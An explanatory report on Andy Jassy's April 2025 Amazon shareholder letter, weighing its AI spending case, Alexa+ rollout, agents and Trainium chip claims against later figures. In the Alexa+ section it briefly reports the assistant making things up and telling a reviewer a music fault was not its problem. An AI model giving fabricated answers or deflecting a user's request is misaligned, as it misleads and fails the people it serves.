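# Andy Jassy's April 2025 shareholder letter on AI

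## What is the letter, and what does it say about AI?

On 10 April 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, published his annual letter to shareholders. He called AI "a once-in-a-lifetime reinvention of everything we know" and gave that belief as a reason to spend very large sums on data centres and chips. Amazon is best known as an online shop, but it also owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations. Most of what Jassy writes about the cost of AI concerns AWS.

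Jassy joined Amazon in 1997, when the company was two years old (Del Rey, 2025, *Andy Jassy’s shareholder letter highlights his quest to resurrect the startup*), and took over from its founder, Jeff Bezos, in 2021, according to TechSpot. Bezos wrote the first annual shareholder letter for the 1997 annual report. Amazon still lists it with the later letters, and Jassy reprints it in full after his own signature. The reprint bears on the AI argument because in it Bezos promised "bold rather than timid investment decisions" and told shareholders that long-term market leadership would come before short-term profit. Jassy adds that all of this is "as true today as it was in 1997".

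Amazon names each shareholder letter after the year under review, so its *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the US securities regulator on 10 April, calls the April 2025 letter the "2024 Letter to Shareholders". The "2025 Letter to Shareholders" is the next one, from 9 April 2026. It is therefore safer to call them the April 2025 letter and the April 2026 letter.

Jassy begins with Amazon's results for 2024. The company had $638 billion in revenue, including $108 billion from AWS, and $68.6 billion in operating income. He then spends several pages on how Amazon invents things, which he attributes to its people continually asking "Why?" He retells the company's history as a series of such questions, such as why it should sell only books and why every company should need its own data centres. Near the end, he lists eight "next generation Whys" about the future. The first four are about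 AI, and the other four are about delivery speed, rural customers, satellite broadband and healthcare.

### Four questions about AI

Jassy's subject is generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or speech on request. He first asks why AI matters so much, and when, and answers in the text Amazon posted that it "is going to reinvent virtually every customer experience we know". "Customer experience" is a business term for any dealing a person has with a product or service, and it is a recurring theme throughout the letter. Nicastro, in *Amazon's Customer Experience Playbook*, counts 88 uses of the word "customer". Jassy expects AI to change the norms in coding, search, shopping, primary care, drug research, robotics, financial services and more. Part of this depends on what he calls "future agentic capabilities". An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user as well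 as answering questions.

Next he asks, in the voice of a doubtful shareholder, why Amazon should "invest this much this quickly". He points to more than a thousand generative AI applications that Amazon is building, and to the tools that AWS is building for other firms. These tools include Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers, and Nova, Amazon's own family of models. He then turns to capital spending, or money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

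The third question is why chips and AI cost customers so much. In answering it, Jassy distinguishes training, which creates or updates a model, from inference, the work a finished model does each time someone uses it. He expects inference to make up most of the cost of AI and to become cheaper, partly through Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips. The fourth question is why personal assistants have not taken off, and in response he discusses Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's voice assistant.

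Quotations from these passages vary a little because a second version of the letter circulates. Corey Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, added sceptical side notes to the letter in Jassy and Quinn (2025), *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s 2024 Letter to Shareholders*. In that copy, Nova offers customers "lower cost inference". The official letter and the excerpt on Amazon's news site have "lower cost and latency" (latency is the delay before a model responds).

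### The argument for spending now

Jassy does not set his case out formally, but the first two answers yield a fairly clear argument:

1. Generative AI will reinvent virtually every customer experience.
2. A company that does not plan to use it "will not be competitive".
3. Demand is already unusual. Amazon's AI revenue is growing at "triple digit" percentages a year and has reached a "multi-billion-dollar" annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.
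4. AWS has to pay for data centres and chips many months before it can charge anyone for them, and then earns the money back over many years.
5. So Amazon should invest aggressively now.

Jassy gives little evidence for the first premise. He says companies already save "a lot of money" by using AI for customer service, translation, workflow and similar tasks. That is evidence of cheaper operations, not of a reinvented customer experience. In a side note, Quinn asks why the claim should be true and whether people want it to be. He writes that many users are tired of finding AI where it does not belong.

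The second premise applies to Amazon in two ways. As a retailer, Amazon must adopt AI or fall behind. As the owner of AWS, it gains if other companies believe they must do the same, since many of them will rent their AI from AWS. Jassy is therefore warning potential customers as well as informing shareholders. A company can act on that warning without owning data centres, so the case for owning them, and for building them early, rests on the third and fourth premises.

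The fourth premise is a claim about timing and cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its net purchases of property and equipment. According to figures attached to the Form 8-K, Amazon's operations brought in $115.9 billion in 2024 and its net purchases came to $77.7 billion, leaving free cash flow of $38.2 billion. Operating cash had grown by 36 per cent in a year, but purchases had grown by 61 per cent, so free cash flow rose by only 4 per cent. (In the letter Jassy quotes $36.2 billion, a stricter measure that also takes account of leases.) He asks shareholders to accept this pressure on free cash flow on the grounds that the same pattern has led to "attractive" long-term cash flow and returns at AWS before.

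That precedent is real, as AWS revenue had grown from $4.6 billion to $108 billion in ten years. How well it applies to AI depends partly on how long the new assets last, because a chip that ages quickly has less time to earn back its price. Jassy gives data centres a useful life of at least 15 to 20 years, but he gives no figure for AI chips, which he describes as much more expensive than ordinary processors.

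Jassy then responds to the objection that cheaper AI might shrink the revenue meant to repay the investment. He argues that a lower price per unit will lead customers to use so much more AI that total spending goes up, as he says happened when AWS made computing and storage cheaper.

None of the premises is enough to determine how much to spend. The letter gives no figure for past or planned capital spending, and Jassy doesn't say what level of demand would make Amazon slow down. Earlier in the letter, he says Amazon's managers distinguish "two-way door" decisions, which are easy to reverse, from "one-way door" decisions, which are hard to reverse and should be made more methodically. He never says which kind the AI investment is, though a building meant to last 15 years or more looks closer to the one-way kind.

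### Forecasts and convictions

Jassy writes that the change will not "all happen in a year or two", but "it won't take ten either". Counted from April 2025, that means it should still be incomplete in the spring of 2027 and complete before the spring of 2035. An unfinished transformation in late 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast, which sets no milestones along the way.

Several of his narrower claims are easier to test:

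| Jassy's claim | When | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference will become "meaningfully more efficient" | "in the next couple of years" | The cost of running a model on a fixed task |
| Inference will make up the "overwhelming majority" of AI cost | No date | How spending divides between training and inference |
| Cheaper AI will lead to more total spending on AI | No date | Total spending as unit prices fall |
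| Alexa+ will play "an even more vital role" for hundreds of millions of customers | No date | How many people use it, and what for |

Other sentences express conviction. Jassy introduces the line about a once-in-a-lifetime reinvention with "We continue to believe", and no observation could show whether an invention was the only one of its kind in a lifetime. His assurance that aggressive investment will serve shareholders well is also a judgement, although later returns can count for or against it. The warning about competitiveness sounds like a forecast but is hard to test, because it covers companies that "aren't planning" to use AI, and few large companies would describe themselves that way.

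The revenue figures are factual claims about the present, but they were too vague for an outsider to make much use of. Growth in "triple digit" percentages could mean that revenue doubled in a year or rose tenfold, and Jassy does not say how many billions "multi-billion" stands for.

### Offices, speed and small teams

AI also appears in the half of the letter about company culture, in a passage on working in the same room. Jassy argues that people invent better in person than remotely, and that "there has never been a more important time" to invent well because customer experiences are about to be reinvented. The prediction that begins his spending argument therefore also supports his case for office attendance. He bases the claim about working in person on his own experience and cites no data. Quinn objects that many Amazon employees he knows commute to an office and then spend the day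 on video calls with colleagues in other offices.

The letter's passages on speed and lean teams are less closely connected to AI. Jassy calls speed "a leadership decision" and describes a feeling of "closing windows all around us". He wants fewer managers relative to other staff, and reports more than 375 changes made after employees sent him examples of bureaucracy. He recalls that 13 people built S3, the AWS storage service, and that 11 built EC2, its service for renting computing power. He does not mention AI in any of these passages. Del Rey reads the letter as part of a wider effort to bring back the startup that Amazon once was, and that effort would make sense without AI. Competition connects these passages to AI. Jassy writes that if Amazon does not give customers something better quickly, "somebody else will", and he describes AI as moving faster than almost anything seen in technology.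 The letter is unusual in both praising leaders who get by with few resources and defending very large spending on equipment.

### What changed since April 2024

A year earlier, Jassy had been more guarded. In the April 2024 letter, which Amazon calls the 2023 letter, he wrote that generative AI "may be the largest technology transformation since the cloud", and "perhaps since the Internet". He organised that letter around "primitives", his word for basic building blocks that developers can combine as they like, and presented generative AI as the next set. He divided the field into three layers: chips and tools for companies that build models, services such as Bedrock for companies that adapt existing models, and finished applications.

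Jassy had already expressed the central idea in his 2024 letter, where he expected AWS's tools to help "transform virtually every customer experience that we know". That line came at the end of a description of AWS's products. In April 2025 he began his argument with the idea and added a timetable, a warning to companies that hold back and a defence of the spending. In 2024 he also wrote that nearly all leading models had been trained on Nvidia's chips, while in 2025 he complains of "one chip provider", without naming Nvidia, and calls it "pricey".

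### What Jassy leaves out

The letter does not discuss the safety, misuse or regulation of AI. The April 2024 letter briefly mentioned two related subjects, the protection of customers' data and Guardrails, a Bedrock feature that limits which questions an application will answer. The 2025 letter mentions neither.

Amazon already had a policy on severe risks when the letter came out. It had endorsed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 (AWSInsider, 2024), and it published a Frontier Model Safety Framework in early 2025. In the framework, Amazon promises not to release its own most advanced models without safeguards if they pass set danger thresholds in weapons proliferation, hacking or the automation of AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a nonprofit research group's comparison of twelve companies' policies, finds that Amazon's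 framework includes conditions for halting a model's release but none for halting its development.

Jassy also says nothing about jobs in the letter, although the early uses of AI he lists, including customer service and translation, are work that people do. He describes the gain as "cost avoidance" without saying whose work the savings come from. In a message to employees that Amazon published in June 2025, he again described generative AI as a once-in-a-lifetime technology and said he expected it to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

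## What became of the thousand applications, Alexa+ and agents?

### More than 1,000 applications

Jassy wrote in April 2025 that Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI applications "being built". He did not say what counts as an application. The examples in his June 2025 message to staff range from Alexa+ to Recommended Size, a feature that predicts which clothing size will fit a shopper. If each counts as one application, the total is a poor guide to how much Amazon was building or what it was worth. "Being built" also leaves unclear how many applications customers could already use, and the letter gives no revenue or savings figures for any of them.

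Jassy repeated the figure over the next two months in different words. On a call with analysts on 1 May, transcribed in AllMind AI's *AMZN Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he spoke of the "thousand plus AI applications we're building". The June message, published by Amazon, refers to "over 1,000 Generative AI services and applications in progress or built". Because that version includes services and finished work, the letter, the call and the message don't show how much progress Amazon made. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) listed many new AI products but gave no new total.

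At the annual shareholder meeting in May 2025, Jassy sorted Amazon's uses of generative AI into two groups (Del Rey, 2025, *Andy Jassy makes the case for Amazon’s extraordinary AI spending*). The first, "cost avoidance and productivity", included a rebuilt customer service chatbot, tools that help sellers write listings, and demand forecasts. The second, "altogether new customer experiences", included Alexa+, summaries of customer reviews, and Rufus, an assistant in Amazon's shopping app. The first group fits poorly with the letter, in which Jassy describes all 1,000 applications as attempts to change customer experiences. A better demand forecast, for example, may speed up a delivery, but the customer never interacts with the forecast.

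In his June message, Jassy says more about the use of the cost-saving applications than about their savings. Nearly half a million sellers were using the listing tools, and more than 50,000 advertisers had used Amazon's AI advertising tools in the first quarter of 2025. He calls the new listings "measurably better" and credits AI with cheaper and faster delivery, but gives no figures for either claim.

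Jassy (2026) gives a more concrete example in an extract from the April 2026 letter. Six engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, to rebuild the software that runs models on Bedrock in 76 days. He says the job would normally take 40 people about a year. By those figures, roughly one and a quarter person-years of work replaced 40. However, the 40 is Amazon's own estimate, since the rebuild was never done the normal way, and Jassy describes the six engineers as "very skilled". It is also a single project, which he chose as an illustration.

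Among the new customer experiences, the shopping assistant has the largest reported audience. In June 2025, when it was called Rufus, Jassy put its users at "tens of millions". Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 (CX Dive, 2026). By October, Amazon claimed more than 400 million users over the previous 12 months, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). That count includes anyone who tried the assistant once, and presumably people who used it when it was still Rufus.

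Jassy also told analysts that US customers who use the assistant spend 50 per cent more per order than those who don't, up from 40 per cent a quarter earlier. That doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because shoppers with a large or complicated purchase may be more likely to ask for help.

Healthcare is another field on Jassy's list. In its results for the quarter ending in March 2026, Amazon said that virtual care visits had nearly tripled in a year and that most of them now came through Health AI, an assistant that can book appointments and manage prescriptions. This is closer to the kind of change Jassy predicts, since patients are reaching clinicians in a different way. But Amazon also offers Prime members up to five free virtual visits, which could explain part of the increase.

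### What Alexa+ was supposed to do

In the letter, Jassy defines a great personal assistant as one that can answer almost any question and also "get things done on your behalf". To act for a user, an assistant must work out which service can do the job, pass on the right details, such as a time and an address, and handle the response. Amazon says Alexa+ is built on large language models and can coordinate tens of thousands of services. Mistakes matter more in such a system, because a user can ignore a wrong answer but may have to pay for a wrong order.

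The letter credits Alexa+ with a long list of actions:

- playing music and video, and moving either from one device to another
- setting alarms and timers, and controlling a smart home
- ordering from hundreds of millions of products
- booking restaurants and Uber rides, and buying concert tickets
- announcing a favourite artist's tour
- finding a plumber
- remembering whatever a customer has done on Amazon.

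The older Alexa could already play music and set timers. Alexa+ improved more on bookings and errands that involve other companies, and on handling several requests in sequence.

Hardly any consumers had Alexa+ when Jassy described it in the present tense and called it "pretty game-changing for consumers". Goldman (2025) reported in *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here* that Amazon had announced it in February 2025 at $20 a month, with no extra charge for members of its Prime subscription programme. Amazon promised the first invitations for late March. On 1 May Jassy put the number of users at just over 100,000, or about one for every 6,000 of the 600 million Alexa devices he cites in the letter. The next day, Gülen (2025) reported in *Alexa+ reaches 100,000 users but misses key features* that bedtime stories and gift ideas, both part of the February demonstration, were not yet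 available.

Reuters reporters then searched dozens of news sites, the main social networks and Amazon's own product reviews without finding a user they could verify, according to Business Day's *Alexa+, tell me where you are* (2025). Amazon replied that hundreds of thousands of people had access, most of them customers who had asked for it. It also said users did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which makes the lack of public reviews harder to explain. Three people familiar with Alexa+ told Reuters that it was slow to answer some questions, occasionally made things up and cost a lot to run. On 21 May, Del Rey still described Alexa+ users as "hard to find".

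### How Alexa+ spread

The evidence improved over the summer. In June, The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* cited users' posts on Reddit and Facebook, although nobody on its staff had access to the assistant. In July, a reviewer for Fortune (2025) had trouble with Spotify and was surprised when Alexa+ advised unplugging the speaker and plugging it back in. The assistant replied, in effect, that this was not its problem. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, said the company was "testing a few of the boundaries" of Alexa's personality. This was one person's experience with an early version, but it involved playing music, one of the simplest actions on Jassy's list.

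In December 2025, Panay told Fortune (2025) that Amazon had more than 150 partners helping Alexa+ to book tables, order food and call cars, and that it needed more. Dataconomy (2026) reported the following month that 97 per cent of Amazon's devices could run the new assistant. In early February 2026, ten months after the letter, Amazon opened it to customers across the US, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). Mexico, the UK, Italy and Spain followed in the spring, while early access in Japan began only on 29 October, as the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch (2026) reported.

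Prime costs $139 a year in the US, while Alexa+ at its original price of $20 a month would cost $240 a year, so few Americans have a reason to buy Alexa+ on its own. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Amazon was also giving it to every US owner of a Fire TV device, with or without Prime. Any return on Alexa+ probably has to come mainly from shopping, advertising and Prime memberships.

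When it announced new Alexa devices in October 2026, Amazon (2026) claimed an audience in the hundreds of millions. Its earlier figures were much smaller, but they also measured different things:

| Date | Amazon's figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | More than 100,000 | People using Alexa+ | AllMind AI |
| Mid-May 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | Customers with access | Business Day |
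| June 2025 | More than 1 million | People with access | The Verge |
| January 2026 | Tens of millions | People who could choose to upgrade | Dataconomy |
| March 2026 | Tens of millions | Prime members using Alexa+ | Modern Retail |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Customers using "the new Alexa experiences" | Amazon |

The October figure may well include Alexa for Shopping, which alone had more than 400 million users, so it is not a count of people using Alexa+. The 600 million figure refers to Alexa devices in the April 2025 letter and to "active endpoints", including cars, offices, Fire TV and Prime Video, in the April 2026 letter. One household can have several of these without using Alexa+. The March 2026 figure is the most recent one that clearly refers to people using Alexa+.

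People with Alexa+ seem to use it more than they used the old version. In the April 2026 letter, Jassy reports that customers talk to Alexa twice as much, complete three times as many purchases on devices, stream 25 per cent more music and use smart home controls 50 per cent more. Purchases may have risen from a low base, since Reuters had noted that voice shopping never caught on with the original Alexa. None of these figures measures how often Alexa+ does what a customer asked, and a customer who has to repeat a request also talks to it more. Jassy calls Alexa "still early in its journey".

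### Agents

Apart from the Alexa+ passage, the April 2025 letter mentions agents only in the line about "future agentic capabilities" and in a list of what AWS is developing, which includes tools for creating and managing agents.

Jassy was more candid three weeks later, on the 1 May call, when he described the technology for building agents that take actions as "quite primitive" and in need of "constant human supervision". He put agents' accuracy on multi-step tasks at 30 to 60 per cent, as Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* also reported. These tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step task only about 35 per cent of the time.

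Amazon's proposed remedy was Nova Act, a model trained to operate a web browser. Developers use it to break a job into small commands, such as searching or checking out, and can add instructions, such as to refuse extra insurance. Jassy's goal was for it to be more than 90 per cent accurate. Outlook Business reports that Nova Act also powers Alexa+, so the letter's confident list of actions looks premature.

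By late 2026 AWS was selling agents and the means to build them. Besides Kiro, its products included Quick, a desktop app that can search a worker's email and files and carry out tasks, and versions of Connect for customer service, hiring, supply chains and healthcare. Customers building their own agents can run them on AgentCore, a part of Bedrock. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), AgentCore has tens of thousands of customers, who deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous three quarters combined. The number of developers using Kiro more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

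This is good evidence that businesses are trying agents, and it fits with the rapid growth of Bedrock as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the agents work well, because a company can deploy an agent as a trial and then abandon it. Deployment counts also do not measure accuracy, which Jassy raised as a problem in May 2025.

AWS has also begun to sell ways to restrain agents. AgentCore lets customers limit what an agent can do. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced a preview of Strands Box, which keeps an agent within rules set by its developer and is intended to help prevent "unintended harm".

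Amazon has been less welcoming to other companies' agents in its own shop, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta. Jassy told analysts the next month that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great", and that he expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use on Amazon. He argues that Amazon's assistant already knows a customer's past purchases, address and payment details. Constantin reports that Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Jassy is not a neutral judge of outside agents, because they could come between Amazon and its customers, and blocking an agent makes it less useful for shopping on Amazon.

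### The June 2025 message to staff

In the same message that repeated the figure of 1,000, Jassy explained why he expected Amazon's corporate workforce, which GeekWire put at around 350,000 people, to shrink. He told employees that as agents spread, Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work, though the exact net effect was hard to know. He advised them to learn about AI, experiment with it and work out how to do more with "scrappier teams", so lean teams were now part of his plans for AI. By late October 2025, Fortune was presenting layoffs at Amazon as a sign that middle managers would be the first to lose their jobs to AI. The layoffs followed Jassy's forecast but may have had other causes.

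## Was Jassy right that AI would get cheaper and that inference would dominate its cost?

Jassy's explanation of why AI costs so much contains four claims, and each could be right even if the others are wrong:

- Chips are the main reason AI is expensive.
- Trainium2 offers 30 to 40 per cent better price-performance than the GPU servers available to rent in April 2025. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.)
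- Inference will make up the overwhelming majority of future AI cost.
- A lower cost per unit will increase total spending on AI.

### Are chips to blame?

Jassy calls chips "the biggest culprit", and there is good evidence that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, put its typical gross margin at about 75 per cent, which means a chip that costs $10,000 to produce sells for $40,000. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, still saw "huge markups" among the chipmakers Amazon competes with. Google, like Amazon, offers an alternative to Nvidia. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that, on one model, Google's chip did up to 50 per cent more work per dollar than two of Nvidia's recent chips. All three articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research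 firm that sells data on the chip industry.

A large markup doesn't prove that chips are the largest cost, however. Power, buildings, networking and staff also cost money, and software affects how much useful work a chip does in an hour. *DIFFLET* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running image and video models on a single Trainium2 chip. On four models, the software returned results 3 to 8.5 times faster than a basic set-up that reloads the model for every request. Since AWS rents the chip by the hour, a busy server would produce each image or video far more cheaply at the same chip price. But the basic set-up was easy to beat, and part of the gain came from estimating some steps instead of computing them in full.

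Quinn writes in his notes on the letter, "Jassy and Quinn", that cost wasn't "really a factor" for almost all customers in April 2025, because they were still finding out what AI could do. If Quinn is right, cheaper chips would not have changed customers' behaviour much at the time, though Jassy could still be right about why AI is expensive.

### What 30 to 40 per cent means

Price-performance depends on what a machine costs and how much work it does. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compares two AWS servers with Nvidia chips running the same model. One cost 1.81 times as much per hour as the other but handled 1.82 to 2.13 times as many requests, so each request cost 1 to 15 per cent less.

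If price-performance improves by 30 per cent, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much work. The same work then costs 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 per cent of the old price, a saving of 23 per cent. A 40 per cent improvement saves 29 per cent. CRN's *Andy Jassy* and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Andy Jassy reiterates the need to spend billions* (2025) both correctly reported the figure of 30 to 40 per cent as price-performance, but it is easy to misread as a price cut.

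In his April 2026 letter, which Amazon excerpted on its news site, Jassy put Trainium2's advantage at "about 30%", the bottom of his earlier range, and said Trainium3 was 30 to 40 per cent better than Trainium2.

| Comparison | Gain in price-performance | Saving on the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 and GPU servers (April 2025 letter) | 30–40% | 23–29% |
| Trainium2 and comparable GPUs (April 2026 letter) | About 30% | About 23% |
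| Trainium3 and Trainium2 (April 2026 letter) | 30–40% | 23–29% |
| Trainium3 and the GPUs compared with Trainium2 (calculated from the two rows above) | 69–82% | 41–45% |

The last row compares Trainium3 with GPUs from an earlier generation, so it doesn't show how Trainium3 performs against Nvidia's current chips.

There is little independent evidence for the Trainium2 figure. Ma and colleagues identify the GPU servers in the comparison as AWS's P5e and P5en, but they cite Amazon for the figure and ran no GPU tests of their own. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, also attributes the figure to AWS.

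Customers' experiences differ. Karakuri, a company building a Japanese language model, says Trainium cut its training costs by more than half, but the claim appears on a page where AWS promotes the chip. According to internal Amazon documents, the AI company Cohere reportedly found Trainium 1 and 2 to be "underperforming" Nvidia's H100. Telecomlive's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*, which relays a Business Insider report, adds that access to Trainium2 was "extremely limited" and that service disruptions were frequent. A slower chip can still be better value if it is cheap enough, but customers don't benefit from the low price during disruptions.

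AWS also has some control over price-performance because it sets the price. McLaughlin and Gardizy report in *Amazon Undercuts Nvidia With Aggressive AI Chip Discounts* that one long-standing customer said AWS had offered it Trainium servers with the computing power of H100s at 25 per cent of the price. That would be four times as much work per dollar, far more than Jassy claims in the letter. But this was a sales offer to one customer, and such a large discount may mean AWS was having trouble persuading customers to switch.

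### An outside test of Trainium3

The evidence for Trainium3 is better. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports the chip's first results on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test that replays real sessions of AI agents writing code. Amazon submitted the results, and its engineers helped SemiAnalysis validate some related experiments on the chip. Per dollar, Trainium3 beat every other chip tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin.

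Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, gives the details. The test drew on 393 coding sessions that users had shared, and every system ran the same large open model. Trainium3 produced between 1.98 and 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, depending on how quickly each user received them. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.)

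Nearly all of that advantage comes from cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.05 an hour to own and run a Trainium3 chip and $2.31, or 2.2 times as much, for a GB300. Trainium3 therefore did only about 4 per cent more work per chip than the GB300 at its best point, and about 10 per cent less at its worst. It was also slower to start responding, with one request in ten waiting at least 4.5 seconds for the first output, compared with 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's system, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). SemiAnalysis calls the results a preview, and according to Nvidia's own figures, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

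These estimates cover what the chips cost their owners, but Jassy's question was why AI is expensive for customers. In the April 2026 letter, he expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to its operating margin. Amazon would keep that part of the saving. On the October 2026 earnings call, he said customers using Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. He did not say how much of that came from Trainium.

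### Who uses Trainium?

When Jassy promoted Trainium2 in April 2025, Quinn challenged him to find "a single customer" using it, other than the large companies AWS puts on stage at its conferences. A year later, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had "largely sold out", that Trainium3 was "nearly fully-subscribed" and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from wide availability.

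In December 2025, Patel and colleagues attributed most of the demand for Trainium2 to one customer, Anthropic, an AI developer in which Amazon owns a stake. That same week, Jassy claimed that more than 100,000 companies used the chip through Bedrock, according to Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). But Bedrock's customers choose a model rather than a chip, and AWS runs most of Bedrock's inference on Trainium, so many of them may never have compared Trainium with an Nvidia chip.

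Software is one reason a company might stay with Nvidia. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) say they liked Trainium3 after using it for a couple of weeks, but they ran into bugs and judged its software "nowhere close" to the maturity of Nvidia's. They describe Trainium as historically good at inference and weaker for research, where engineers keep changing a model's design. Ma and colleagues had similar problems with Trainium2. They had to compile each part of a model in advance for fixed input sizes, which took up to 86 minutes per model. For one video model, the standard version of a key step would not run because it needed 7.96 million instructions and the compiler's limit was 5 million.

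Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Those sales should better show how many companies prefer Trainium.

### Will inference dominate the cost?

Jassy reasons that companies train a model periodically but use it constantly. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and then answers 500 million requests a day at $0.002 each. Inference costs $1 million a day, so after 100 days the developer has spent as much on running the model as on training it. After a year, inference makes up 78 per cent of the total cost.

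Inference's share of the total depends on how popular the model is and how long it stays in use. With 50 million requests a day, inference would make up only 27 per cent after a year. Even with 500 million, it would take 900 days to reach 90 per cent, and developers often release new models much sooner. In a single quarter of 2026, Amazon added both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol to Bedrock. Each new model can add training costs, and developers also spend money on experiments that never become products.

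In October 2026, Jassy said inference brought in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, although large companies were still very early in using it at scale, as Millward reports. This fits his forecast, but well over half is not an overwhelming majority. The figure also covers one cloud company's revenue, while the forecast is about costs across AI. Most of AWS's AI customers presumably use models that someone else trained, so inference may make up a larger share of AWS's AI revenue than of model builders' spending. A direct test would need the model builders' own figures for research, training and inference.

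The boundary between training and inference is also getting less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but its purpose is training. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium for both. If the attempts count as inference, Jassy's forecast that inference would dominate AI's cost is easier to meet.

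### What makes inference cheaper?

Jassy expected better chips and four other improvements to make inference "meaningfully more efficient" within a couple of years. One of the four is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. The small model costs less to run and can do nearly as well on familiar tasks, though it usually loses some ability on difficult ones.

Another is prompt caching, in which a provider stores the results of a model's calculations on a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Agents benefit most, because they typically resend the whole history of the task at each step. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes this reuse as part of its coding test, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the share of input that could come from storage above 95 per cent. The median request in the later Trainium3 test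 had about 142,000 input tokens. If 95 per cent of those came from storage, the model would have about 7,100 new tokens to process.

Model architectures have also improved. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only a few parts of the model. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5 per cent, at a time. This saves a lot of computation, though the whole model still has to fit in memory.

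The last is computing infrastructure, for which the evidence is strongest. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses a mathematical model to estimate how three generations of Nvidia chips affected the cost of running Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. With each generation, a provider could deliver tokens about 25 per cent faster at the same cost per token. Later tests found much larger gains. A summary on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell systems produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, depending on the speed required. The larger figures reflect better software and less precise arithmetic as well as the chips themselves.

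By this measure, Jassy's prediction came true quickly, at least for providers with the newest equipment. However, providers can keep some of the saving on each token instead of lowering their prices, and they have less reason to lower them while capacity is short. In October 2026, Jassy said customers were taking up new AWS capacity "almost as fast" as Amazon installed it, and Millward notes that memory was expensive across the industry. If a shortage raises the rent on a chip by 20 per cent and the chip does the same amount of work, each token costs 20 per cent more.

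Tasks are also getting bigger. By August 2026, long agent sessions accounted for most commercial inference traffic, according to Quilici and colleagues. If the price of a token falls by 80 per cent but an agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chatbot, the job costs twice as much, though the agent may do more. Developers can reduce this effect by using fewer tokens. Amazon says its Strands harness, software that manages an agent's work, cuts the cost of a task by 32 per cent compared with other harnesses using the same models.

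### Does cheaper AI lead to more spending?

Total spending is price multiplied by use, so if the price halves, spending rises only if use more than doubles. If the price falls by 90 per cent, use must grow more than tenfold. Jassy expects spending on AI to rise as its price falls because, he says, this happened with computing and storage at AWS.

Quinn calls this "wishful thinking". He points out that ChatGPT and similar products charge a flat rate, so an extra question costs the user nothing, and people "already use AI as much as they'd like". If he is right, a lower price would mostly reduce what people pay. His argument is reasonable for people typing questions into a chatbot, who have limited time and only so many questions, but it applies less well to businesses that pay by the token or to agents that can work for hours without anyone typing. According to Quilici and colleagues, spending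 on OpenAI's agents for businesses overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

Amazon's results from October 2026 also count against Quinn, because they suggest that Bedrock's customers were nowhere near saturation in 2025. The number of tokens passing through Bedrock had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on the service. Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and said it could become as large as EC2.

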